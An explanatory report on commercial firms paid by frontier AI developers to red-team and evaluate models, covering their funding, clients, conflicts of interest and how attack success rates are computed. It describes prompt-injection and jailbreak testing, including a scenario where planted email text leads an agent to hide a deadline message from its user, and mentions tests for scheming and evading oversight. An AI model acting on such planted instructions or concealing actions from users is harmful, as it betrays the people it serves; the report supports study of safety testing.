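# Commercial evaluation and red-teaming firms paid by frontier AI developers

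## What outside testing of frontier models is and who pays for it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build AI models at or near the highest current capability. They test their own models, and several also let outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, test them, often before release. Some third-party evaluators are government bodies or nonprofit research groups. Others are commercial evaluators, businesses that earn money from testing, and their clients are often the developers whose models they test. Companies likewise pay for their own financial audits, and they choose the auditor.

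Outside tests matter because the public has little other evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that users, insurers, investors and policymakers mostly cannot see how developers build and check their systems. They add that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any test that draws on non-public information. Several of these researchers work for evaluators and would gain from deeper access, but developers' own documents largely support the general picture.

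### Four basic terms

An evaluation measures what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, scores a model's answers to questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model break its rules. A red-teamer might ask for help with a fraud and, when the model refuses, keep rewording the request until the model complies or time runs out.

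Red-teamers try to get past a model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from causing harm. For example, a filter may read each request and block those about building weapons. Developers describe their tests and safeguards in a system card, a document they publish with a model. OpenAI's system card for its o3 model includes findings from outside testers alongside the company's own. Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to financial statements, and the two are alike in one important respect, because the company under scrutiny writes both.

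Evaluations and red-teaming can give different impressions of the same model. A model may know a great deal about dangerous viruses and still very reliably refuse to share that knowledge. Developers therefore tend to test ability before safeguards. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes internal teams that check whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability and, if it has, whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

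### Who does the testing, and with whose money

A developer's own staff know the system best and have the most access to it, but their employer has a launch date to meet. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early.

A developer can also hire a contractor, as Anthropic announced it was doing in September 2026 in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will lead a team that red-teams Anthropic's models, assesses their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their makers intend) and tests their safeguards. Anthropic funds the work directly. Accenture is also an Anthropic customer, and no other organisation has a larger deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc,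 2026).

Other outside testers take no fee from developers. University researchers mostly test released models through the same interface as any customer, so they may pay the developer. METR, a nonprofit that studies how well models act on their own, gets much deeper access but declines developers' fees. It raises its money elsewhere, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

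Government institutes test frontier models with public money. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit the institutes with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed.

The term "third party" covers contractors, unpaid groups and government institutes, so readers can't tell from it whether a tester was paid. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, OpenAI said the American and British government institutes had tested early versions of o3, as had "independent third party labs such as METR, Apollo Research, and Pattern Labs". METR takes no fee, while Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, is a business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly groups METR with Accenture.

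Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that a developer usually either agrees to an outside test or commissions and pays for one. In both cases, they argue, the developer controls the terms. Readers need a separate statement about payment to know which arrangement applied to a given test, and sometimes even the tester's name is missing. Brundage and colleagues observe that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessment without naming who did it.

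### OpenAI's three forms of outside assessment

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) sorts the company's outside assessments by what it asks the assessors to do.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about one of a model's capabilities. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged independent evaluations of the model's ability to work alone over long periods, scheme and evade oversight, plan laboratory work, and carry out cyberattacks. Testers received early versions of the model, and the cybersecurity and biology testers had it both with and without safeguards. Several groups could also read its chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers, which can show that a model is deliberately underperforming because it has noticed it is being tested.

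In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's work without repeating it. OpenAI used this form for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. To estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it, OpenAI retrained the model for harmful ability, an experiment that few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to run. Over several weeks, it shared its methods and results with outside assessors and collected their recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. But because reviewers start from the developer's experiment and data, they can find weak reasoning more easily than a danger that nobody at the company had thought to look for.

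In expert probing, specialists try out the model and give their judgement. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of biology experts a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, and let them try their own scenarios. The experts scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

OpenAI separates this probing from red-teaming. A helpful-only model does not refuse requests, so the experts are judging how useful its knowledge is to a user. Red-teamers attack the safeguards in detail, and their results also supply data for new evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, treats attacks on safeguards as one kind of third-party assessment. It also includes work that OpenAI's three forms do not clearly cover, in which outsiders provide expertise or extra help during a busy period of testing, much as temporary staff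 would.

### What testers get to see

How much a test can establish depends heavily on access. Brundage and colleagues distinguish the levels below. The first three are cumulative, and the fourth is separate. The right-hand column draws mainly on *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | What the tester gets | What it allows |
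|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends requests and reads the answers | Finding the more obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
| Gray-box | A partial view of the workings, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | More accurate estimates of what the model can do and tends to do |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training sets) and its internal activity | Looking for behaviour that questions and answers alone may miss |
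| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training details, logs, internal test results, sometimes interviews | Checking the developer's claims about its own work |

The boundary between black-box and gray-box access varies between papers. Brundage and colleagues count seeing the chain of thought as gray-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box, so a claim of "gray-box access" needs to specify what the access included.

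The time available also limits what a test can show. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that a team with three weeks or less can run its existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed. A short test that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence of safety, whoever paid for it.

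Evaluators' access to developers' documents and staff has grown quickly. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received unredacted internal material and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave it access to the developer's most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. By autumn 2026, developers were letting "embedded" evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week stay.

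Developers largely control outside testing of their models. An unreleased model sits on its developer's computers, and nobody else can lawfully test it without permission, so the developer can set the terms of pre-deployment access, the permission to test before public release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's written safety framework at 25% on replication of tests by third parties, because OpenAI commits to outside testing of safeguards only where it deems a deployment to warrant it. Developers have similar discretion over the embedded pilots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the actual programme far more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat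 Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI fell short of the pledge but credits it for acting voluntarily.

The law has begun to narrow this discretion. Developers that sign the European code agree to obtain independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, but signing is voluntary and Meta has declined. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California's 2026 law sets up a system for recognising independent evaluators but does not require developers to use one.

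### Forms of payment

Testers receive money and other benefits in several ways. They may be paid a fee for the work, as in a consulting contract, or a prize for finding a fault. Software companies have long offered such prizes through "bug bounties", with larger rewards for more serious flaws, and Brundage and colleagues recommend them as a complement to formal tests. A developer can also give free tokens, often as "API credits", which an evaluator may accept even if it takes no cash. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers meter and bill the use of a model, and a large evaluation uses so many that free ones have real value.

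Some testers receive no money from developers and rely on donors, universities or taxpayers. They still depend on the developer for access to a model before its release, so a complete account of what an evaluator gets from a developer would list access as well as money.

OpenAI says that it offers all its third-party assessors compensation, as direct payment, subsidised model use or both, and that some decline because of their "organizational philosophy". An unpaid assessor of an OpenAI model has therefore probably turned down compensation. OpenAI also says that payment never depends on the results of an assessment, which rules out the crudest conflict of interest, a bonus for a favourable finding.

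Both are OpenAI's descriptions of its own practice, and outsiders have little means of checking them. The contract excerpts it published alongside them cover confidentiality and publication but give no prices, and they class the agreement's terms as confidential. OpenAI makes the promise about results only for third-party assessments, which it separates from red-teaming, and the same document has no matching statement about what it pays red-teamers. The promise also leaves open whether a critical evaluator can expect to be hired again.

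### From GPT-4 to a market

The practice in its present form dates from GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the model in August 2022, about seven months before its release, and says it engaged more than 50, in fields from cybersecurity to biological risk. It also gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and judged it ineffective at both. By December 2023 the team was becoming a separate organisation, METR.

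More outside organisations tested later models, and specialised businesses emerged alongside the nonprofits. Apollo Research joined METR in assessing GPT-4o in 2024, and the testers of o3 in 2025 included a commercial security firm and two governments. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still described a small field. They put the full-time staff of nonprofits and public institutes dedicated to safety evaluation at perhaps a few hundred, and listed FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs among the specialists in testing safeguards. That autumn, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems and political pressure on the developers had mounted, Anthropic and Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors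 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

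## The firms and what they sell

Commercial evaluators sell frontier developers private red-teaming, prize contests, software that generates attacks, benchmarks and leaderboards, specialist tests of hacking ability, and training data. Most sell more than one of these, and most also sell to ordinary businesses that use AI. The best-documented firms are Alice, Gray Swan, Irregular, Scale AI and Haize Labs, although Haize Labs stopped being an independent company in September 2026. All are private companies that publish no full accounts, so figures for their revenue and value come mostly from the firms, their investors, or journalists quoting unnamed people.

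### Private red-teaming

Private red-teaming usually happens before a model is released, and the developer receives the results in confidence. Alice, a large seller of this service, began in 2018 as ActiveFence, which monitored consumer platforms for fraud rings, extremist networks and coordinated manipulation. Its analysts logged what they found in a database called Rabbit Hole. The firm now draws its test cases for AI models from those logged attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026).

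The testers look mainly for two weaknesses, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model breaks its own rules. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker slips into material the model will read, such as a web page. Injections matter most for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through other software with little supervision. A hijacked agent can send messages or move files.

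Alice (2026) announced in August 2026 that it had raised $140 million in a round led by the investment fund Apax Digital, bringing its total funding to $280 million. It put its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, at close to $100 million. Reports of its valuation differ. *Schwartz: 'There are infinite ways to break an AI'* (Dina, 2026) notes that the chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told Bloomberg the round valued the firm at close to $1 billion, while the Israeli outlet Calcalist reported $700 million to $800 million. Globes, citing unnamed sources, gave a figure of $800 million in *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m*.

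Alice also says that it works with eight of the ten leading AI developers, a marketing claim that outsiders cannot check. The company does not say which ten it means, and the announcement names only Anthropic, Google and Cohere as developers whose unreleased models it tests. In January, when ActiveFence took its new name, it claimed to protect seven of the ten largest foundation models, according to TechIntelPro's *Alice Emerges as Safety Layer for AI and Social Platforms* (2026). Because the earlier figure counts models rather than companies, the two figures don't show that Alice gained a client. Schwartz declined to tell Bloomberg which models the firm had tested, citing confidentiality.

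### Prize contests

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, sells crowdsourced red-teaming to AI developers. It launched publicly in 2024 and that September opened the Arena, a website where people compete for money by getting AI models to break their rules. In October 2026 it relaunched the site with its largest contest so far. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and a newer developer, Reflection AI, sponsored the $300,000 prize pool.

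Contestants in that round had to hijack agents by indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions where the agent will come across them rather than addressing it directly. Gray Swan released new scenarios every week until 2 November. A person had to direct each agent under test, and the company barred anyone who ignored a misbehaving agent.

Gray Swan's public Arena contests use models with their safeguards on. The company also runs private arenas for developers, sometimes with the safeguards off. It vets the participants in these private arenas and has them sign nondisclosure agreements.

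The number of participants is hard to establish. In its May 2026 funding announcement, Gray Swan said that more than 15,000 researchers and security professionals were attacking models. Matt Fredrikson, its chief executive, gave Kahn a similar number in October but explained that it measured participation in the Arena's channel on Discord, a chat service. An undated company page, *Research-First AI Security*, gives a figure of "over 23,000 red teamers". None of these figures is a count of people who attacked a model in a given month.

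Skilled attackers have also become scarcer. The best performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading chatbots to break their rules. Attacking an agent now takes more technical preparation, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are able and willing to do it. He added that the community would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep it engaged. The new Arena offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Gray Swan invites top performers to join its private work for clients.

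Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026 in a round co-led by the venture firms Wing and Madrona. In the announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) writes that 11 recent system cards cite the company, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but doesn't list the 11. Readers could in principle check the number because system cards are public, but a citation shows only that a developer used Gray Swan's work, not what the developer paid or how well the model did.

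Link also claims that no other AI security company has the same access to the leading developers or is as trusted by them. That is doubtful, since Irregular has the same four large developers as clients.

### Attack software and public prices

Human testers are slow and expensive, so firms also sell programs that attack a model automatically. Gray Swan's Shade runs known kinds of attack against a model or agent before release and again whenever its developers change the code. A companion product, Cygnal, monitors a system in use and blocks behaviour that breaks the customer's rules. Gray Swan says that the Arena has produced more than a million recorded attacks and that it trains both products on them. Developers who sponsor a contest thus help create training data for software that Gray Swan sells to other customers.

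Firms that sell automated attack software compete with free tools. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares ten open-source tools with six commercial ones. Microsoft, the chip maker Nvidia, the Chinese technology company Tencent and the UK AI Security Institute each publish a free tool. Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns, is free for up to 10,000 test requests a month. A firm that charges for automated attacks has to offer something these tools lack, such as newer attacks or staff who can interpret the results.

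Only one of the six commercial products, which include Gray Swan's, has public prices. Enkrypt AI charges $149 a month for one plan and $1,499 for a larger one. These are software subscriptions for companies that build on AI models, so their prices can't be used to estimate the cost of a team of specialists working for weeks on an unreleased frontier model.

No price is public for that kind of work, or for any red-teaming or evaluation contract between a frontier developer and Alice, Gray Swan, Haize Labs or Irregular. The $300,000 in the Arena contest goes to the contestants, and the amount the sponsors pay Gray Swan to run it is also unknown. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a typical engagement costs tens of thousands of dollars or millions.

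### Cyber testing

Irregular specialises in the risk of AI models being used for hacking. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, who met through competitive debating, founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs. It builds simulated computer networks and tests what a model can break into. Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* describes tests of whether a model can get past antivirus software, map an unfamiliar system or run an attack by itself. OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute say that Pattern Labs tested o3 on evading detection, simulated network attacks and exploiting software flaws.

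Building such environments takes skills that are rare outside intelligence agencies and large security companies. Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) says Irregular's environment saves developers from needing hundreds of security staff to test by hand. The firm also helps to write the standards for its field. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* says the firm co-wrote a paper with the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from theft. Its investor Sequoia says Anthropic and the British government use SOLVE, Irregular's method for scoring how hard a hacking challenge is.

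Irregular announced $80 million of funding in September 2025. Sequoia put in $30 million, and a second round of about $50 million followed within weeks. The firm then had 25 employees, and Irregular (2025) reported annual revenue in the "millions". A source close to the deal valued the firm at $450 million (Brandom, 2025, *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models*). A year later it had 50 employees and was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion (Globes, 23 September 2026, *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*). Greenoaks and Thrive Capital, also a major investor in OpenAI, were leading the round, which had not closed.

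These valuations make sense only if investors expect a much larger business. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* cites revenue already in the millions and plenty of room for more. If "millions" meant less than $10 million, Irregular's 2025 valuation was more than 45 times its annual revenue. Alice's valuation is roughly seven to ten times its recurring revenue.

Sequoia also lists OpenAI system cards that cite the firm's evaluations, for GPT-4, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. The GPT-4 entry may refer to a later model with a similar name, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the year Pattern Labs began. Nevo told Globes in September 2026 that Google and OpenAI "have become our clients", but a year earlier the founders had told Calcalist that they already had revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had paid "private consultants" in some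 instances, but did not say which testers it meant.

### Leaderboards and training data

Scale AI is far larger than the specialist testers, and testing is a small part of what it does. Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded it in 2016, and it grew by paying large numbers of people to label, write and grade the data developers use to train their models. In November 2023 it set up an evaluation group called the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL), which began publishing leaderboards in May 2024.

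A SEAL leaderboard ranks models by their scores on questions that Scale mostly keeps private, so that developers cannot train on the answers. Scale also said it would rank a model only the first time its developer encountered a set of questions. Scale's best-known test, made with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The two organisations offered question writers $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000.

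Anyone can read the leaderboards for free, so their commercial value to Scale is probably indirect. They show that the company can recruit experts and measure models carefully, the same skills it sells to developers who need training data. A low score may also suggest what data a developer should buy next. This is an inference from how the business works, and no public evidence shows that Scale designs its tests to create demand.

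Scale provides the clearest public figures on how much a supplier can earn from a single developer. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google, Scale's largest customer, had spent about $150 million with it in 2024, or about 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue that year. Google had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025 but prepared to leave after Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale. In July, Scale laid off about 14% of its staff, and its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said it had expanded its data business too fast. SEAL continued to publish and released a new programming test, SWE-Bench Pro, that September. These revenue figures cover the whole company, mainly its data business, and Scale reports none for evaluation alone.

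Smaller firms also help to improve the models they test. Nevo told Globes that Irregular now strengthens models' defences and helps to train them to be safer. Alice says its work before release helps to "harden" models against attack. Developers have reason to want this, since the people who found a weakness often know best how to fix it. But a firm may later test a model that it helped to train.

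### Haize Labs after its sale

Beacon Software, a Toronto holding company, announced on 17 September 2026 that it had bought Haize Labs, which older accounts describe as an independent New York company that red-teams frontier models. Neither side disclosed the price. *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (Nichols, 2026) describes Beacon as an "AI rollup", a company that buys many small software businesses and rebuilds them with AI.

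The Haize Labs team is now Beacon's applied AI research group. Leonard Tang, who co-founded and ran Haize Labs, has become Beacon's vice president of AI research, and his co-founder Steve Li has also joined Beacon. *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the group will serve Beacon's 45 software companies, whose customers include campgrounds and construction firms. Its first priority is AI infrastructure that those companies can share. Dina describes Haize Labs' work for frontier developers in the past tense, and Beacon has announced no plan to continue it.

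Little is documented about the firm's earlier years. Dina dates its founding to 2024, but Simplify's *Haize Labs*, a job-site profile, gives 2023. Simplify also lists a first funding round of $12.5 million from the venture firm General Catalyst in August 2024. Citing the news site BetaKit, it names Air Canada, Deloitte, Epic Games and OpenAI as past clients. If that list is right, most of the named clients were already ordinary businesses.

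By August 2026, Haize Labs was building business software at least as much as it was testing other companies' models. A profile from that month, three weeks before the sale, describes the firm auditing customers' data, helping them build agents, and checking the results against human experts. The profile came from AI Engineer, a conference organiser, and drew on company sources.

Companies have also bought, or agreed to buy, other sellers of attack software. The Agent Security Index lists SPLX as part of the security company Zscaler and Enkrypt AI as part of the software company Anaconda, and says that the security company CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Dreadnode. A firm can therefore stop being an independent tester within months, even if its product continues.

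### How few buyers there are

The named clients overlap heavily. The table combines the firms' own statements with press reports, and it probably misses some confidential clients.

| Firm | AI developers named as clients or sponsors | Other customers named |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Anthropic, Google, Cohere, Nvidia, Amazon, Black Forest Labs | TikTok, and the consumer platforms of Google, Meta and Amazon |
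| Gray Swan | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Reflection AI | Snowflake (a partner and investor) |
| Irregular | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | The UK government |
| Haize Labs, before its sale | OpenAI | Air Canada, Deloitte, Epic Games |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each appear in three of the four rows, and Meta appears in two as an AI developer. Some other developers buy little or nothing. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question. Alice's marketing claim implies that the company considers about ten developers worth counting.

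The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage share of a market, gives a rough idea of the concentration. Regulators normally apply it to sellers, but it works equally well for buyers. If ten developers bought equal amounts of testing, the index would be 10 × 10², or 1,000. If four bought it all equally, the index would be 4 × 25², or 2,500. If, more realistically, four bought 20% each and six smaller developers split the rest equally, it would be about 1,670. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

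The true shares are unknown, so these numbers are only illustrations. Judging by the client names, Irregular seems to be near the concentrated end, with four developers and some government work. Alice is probably much less concentrated, because it had a large business with consumer platforms before it tested any AI models.

Having so few possible buyers weakens a seller. A firm with four equal clients loses a quarter of its revenue when one leaves, and it can't easily find a replacement. Its costs don't fall as fast, because it has already hired specialists and built test environments that few others need. A large client can also press for a lower price or stricter secrecy, knowing that the seller has few alternatives, or replace the seller with its own staff, free tools or a big consultancy such as Accenture.

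Developers also serve as references for the firms they hire. Gray Swan's announcement quotes an investor, Jake Flomenberg of Wing, who presents the firm's place in system cards as the standard that corporate security teams now look for. The developer decides whom to name in its system cards, so a firm that lost the developer's goodwill could lose both the fee and a credential that helps it sell to other customers.

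Developers also depend on the firms, because they have few places to go for difficult cyber testing. The best evidence comes from Irregular's troubles in 2026, when clients' models reached real outside systems during its tests. Nevo told Globes that the firm had lost no clients and was discussing closer partnerships with them. He had a clear incentive to say so, but the reported $1.5 billion valuation, which came after the bad publicity, is consistent with his account. A supplier that is hard to replace can evidently survive a serious technical failure. The episode does not show whether it could as easily survive publishing a finding that embarrassed a client.

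### Selling to businesses that use AI

With so few frontier developers to sell to, the obvious way for these firms to find more customers is to sell to other industries. There are far more banks and retailers, and any that deploy a chatbot need to know whether customers can trick it. Such companies also tend to want a product that monitors the system every day and blocks bad behaviour, which frontier developers mostly supply for themselves.

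Gray Swan has moved quickly in this direction. It raised its $40 million partly to expand its product for businesses. Cygnal now works inside Snowflake's data platform, and Snowflake's investment arm joined the round. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announces similar connections with Bifrost and TrueFoundry, two services that route companies' AI traffic. The firm claims more than 20 customers across developers and businesses. If those include the four large developers and Reflection AI, there are at least 15 or so others. Revenue is hard to infer from a customer count, since one developer could pay more than all the businesses together.

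Alice has the strongest claim to be financially independent of any one developer. It says its AI business has grown by more than 500% in two years. But it does not publish how its revenue of nearly $100 million is split among AI developers, businesses that deploy AI, and consumer platforms. Some customers also belong to more than one of these groups. Google buys both tests of its models and protection for its platforms, while Meta and Amazon use Alice on their platforms and also develop AI. A dispute with one of these companies could put two sources of income at risk.

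Irregular has moved the least beyond working for the large AI developers. Its other named customers are governments, and Nevo's account of the past year is mainly about doing more for the developers. Haize Labs has moved the furthest, since it now works for the owner of a group of ordinary software businesses.

For the firms that still test frontier models, having business customers reduces the financial risk of losing a developer, but the firms still depend on developers in other ways. Gray Swan relies on its standing with developers to sell to businesses, and it uses attacks on the developers' models to improve its products. Alice makes a similar pitch, naming Anthropic, Google and Cohere in the opening lines of its funding announcement. Either firm would probably find it harder to win business customers if it lost its frontier clients.

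Selling to businesses also gives firms an incentive not to flatter the developers. Alice tells businesses that it closes the gap between a model's built-in safeguards and what each company needs, and that product is worth more if customers believe the gap is wide. In November 2026 the firm published a test of 14 image-generating models with 1,510 hostile requests, and reported that half of the resulting images were unsafe. The result may well be accurate, but it is also good advertising for Alice's product, so it warrants the same caution as a favourable result that a developer has paid for.

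## How a paid red-teaming engagement produces a number

A developer that pays for red-teaming usually wants a number it can act on and later publish, such as an attack success rate of 2%. That number depends on both the model and the choices the developer and the firm make. Few of these contracts are public, so outsiders have to reconstruct the usual steps from sales pages, published contests and system cards, and infer some of the decisions from who controls the model.

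### From scope to report

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that reads and answers email. The developer and the firm first agree on which version of the model to test, in which uses and for which dangers. The developer usually makes the final decision, because it knows its launch plans and pays for the work. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a sales page, offers contests "scoped to your priority risk areas" and automated attacks adapted to the client's own policies. The firm can suggest testing for dangers that the developer has overlooked, but if the developer won't pay for those tests, the results won't cover them.

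The two sides then turn the scope into test cases, often called scenarios, each with its own forbidden behaviour. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains how Gray Swan built 41 scenarios for a contest. Each has a harmless task for the agent, a place where the attacker can plant text, a harmful action, and rules for what counts as a successful attack. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox, and has to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The firm usually drafts the scenarios, and the client supplies the policies that define forbidden behaviour. Clients may also help draft them, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta did for that contest.

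The client controls the model, so it decides what access the testers get and which safeguards stay on. A test with the extra safeguards off measures how well the model itself resists attacks, while leaving them on brings the test closer to what a real attacker would face.

The firm runs the attack, and its staff, contestants or software choose the methods and keep adjusting them. The size of the effort, in people, days and attempts, is more of a joint decision, since the firm knows what it needs and the client sets the deadline and budget. Test attackers have advantages that most criminals lack. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers could read the agent's whole conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn to do it, so the results don't cover attackers who work on an agent over several exchanges.

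The firm usually writes the rules for judging which attempts succeeded and has software apply them. In the same contest, one program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks to succeed, so an agent that took the harmful action but told the user about it counted as having resisted.

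That rule lowered the published rates substantially. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the second check, so the published success rate was 8.5%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, only about a quarter of the attempts in which it took the harmful action passed the second check. Its published rate of 0.5% therefore implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

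The client alone decides what to fix. It can train the model on the successful attacks, add a filter, or accept the risk and release the model. It also decides whether to pay for a retest. Gray Swan sells comparisons between successive versions of a model and between safeguard settings, which would show whether a fix had worked.

Retests are easy to misread. A developer may have blocked little beyond the attacks it was shown, so the retest should include new ones. Results also vary by chance, because a model can respond differently to the same input. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time, although nobody had fixed anything. If an attack works half the time, one failure on retest proves very little, and even five failures in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

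Finally, the firm reports to the client. Gray Swan promises reproducible transcripts, severity judgements, and raw data on every attempt. Its *Test Safety at Scale* presents contest findings as material for developers to cite in system cards and regulatory submissions. The client chooses which results to put in its system card, and the contract may limit what the firm can publish.

### Attack success rate after k attempts

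The attack success rate after k attempts is the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the forbidden behaviour at least once in k tries. To see how it grows, suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that attempts are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

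1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts allowed (k) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

If 1% of attempts against a model succeed, its developer could truthfully report either that 99% of attacks fail or that attackers succeed in 87% of cases when they get 200 tries. The number of attempts per case can even reverse a comparison between models. If 5% of attempts against a model succeed and testers try once per case, its measured attack success rate is 5%. If 0.1% of attempts against another model succeed and testers try 100 times per case, its measured rate is about 10%, so it looks worse, although each attempt against it is 50 times less likely to work.

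The right k depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. Someone who emails hidden instructions to one company may get only a few tries before anyone notices, while someone who plants them on a popular web page can reach thousands of agents.

Real attempts are not independent, and measured success rates can fall far below what the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. For a first-attempt rate of 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

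The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed in half the scenarios and none succeed in the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 200 attempts at each scenario the attacker has broken only 49% of them, where the formula predicts 87%. More attempts cannot raise the figure above 50%.

Learning has the opposite effect, since attackers who study their failures can make later attempts more likely to work. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against several models began to rise faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because contestants had found an effective strategy and reused it. They also found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. In each of four families, a single person had written every attack. Many attempts can therefore come from only a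 few ideas.

For the same reason, a long run of failures is evidence only about attackers like those who tried. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, p is probably below 0.05% for such attackers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, says of one run of 6,000 failed attempts that it can't rule out success by someone with a more sophisticated approach.

The setting can matter even more than k. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. These two rates equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and a later Anthropic system card uses 14 scenarios for its computer-use test. If the earlier test also had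 14, the safeguards made a difference of three scenarios at 200 attempts.

### The 2025 agent red-teaming contest

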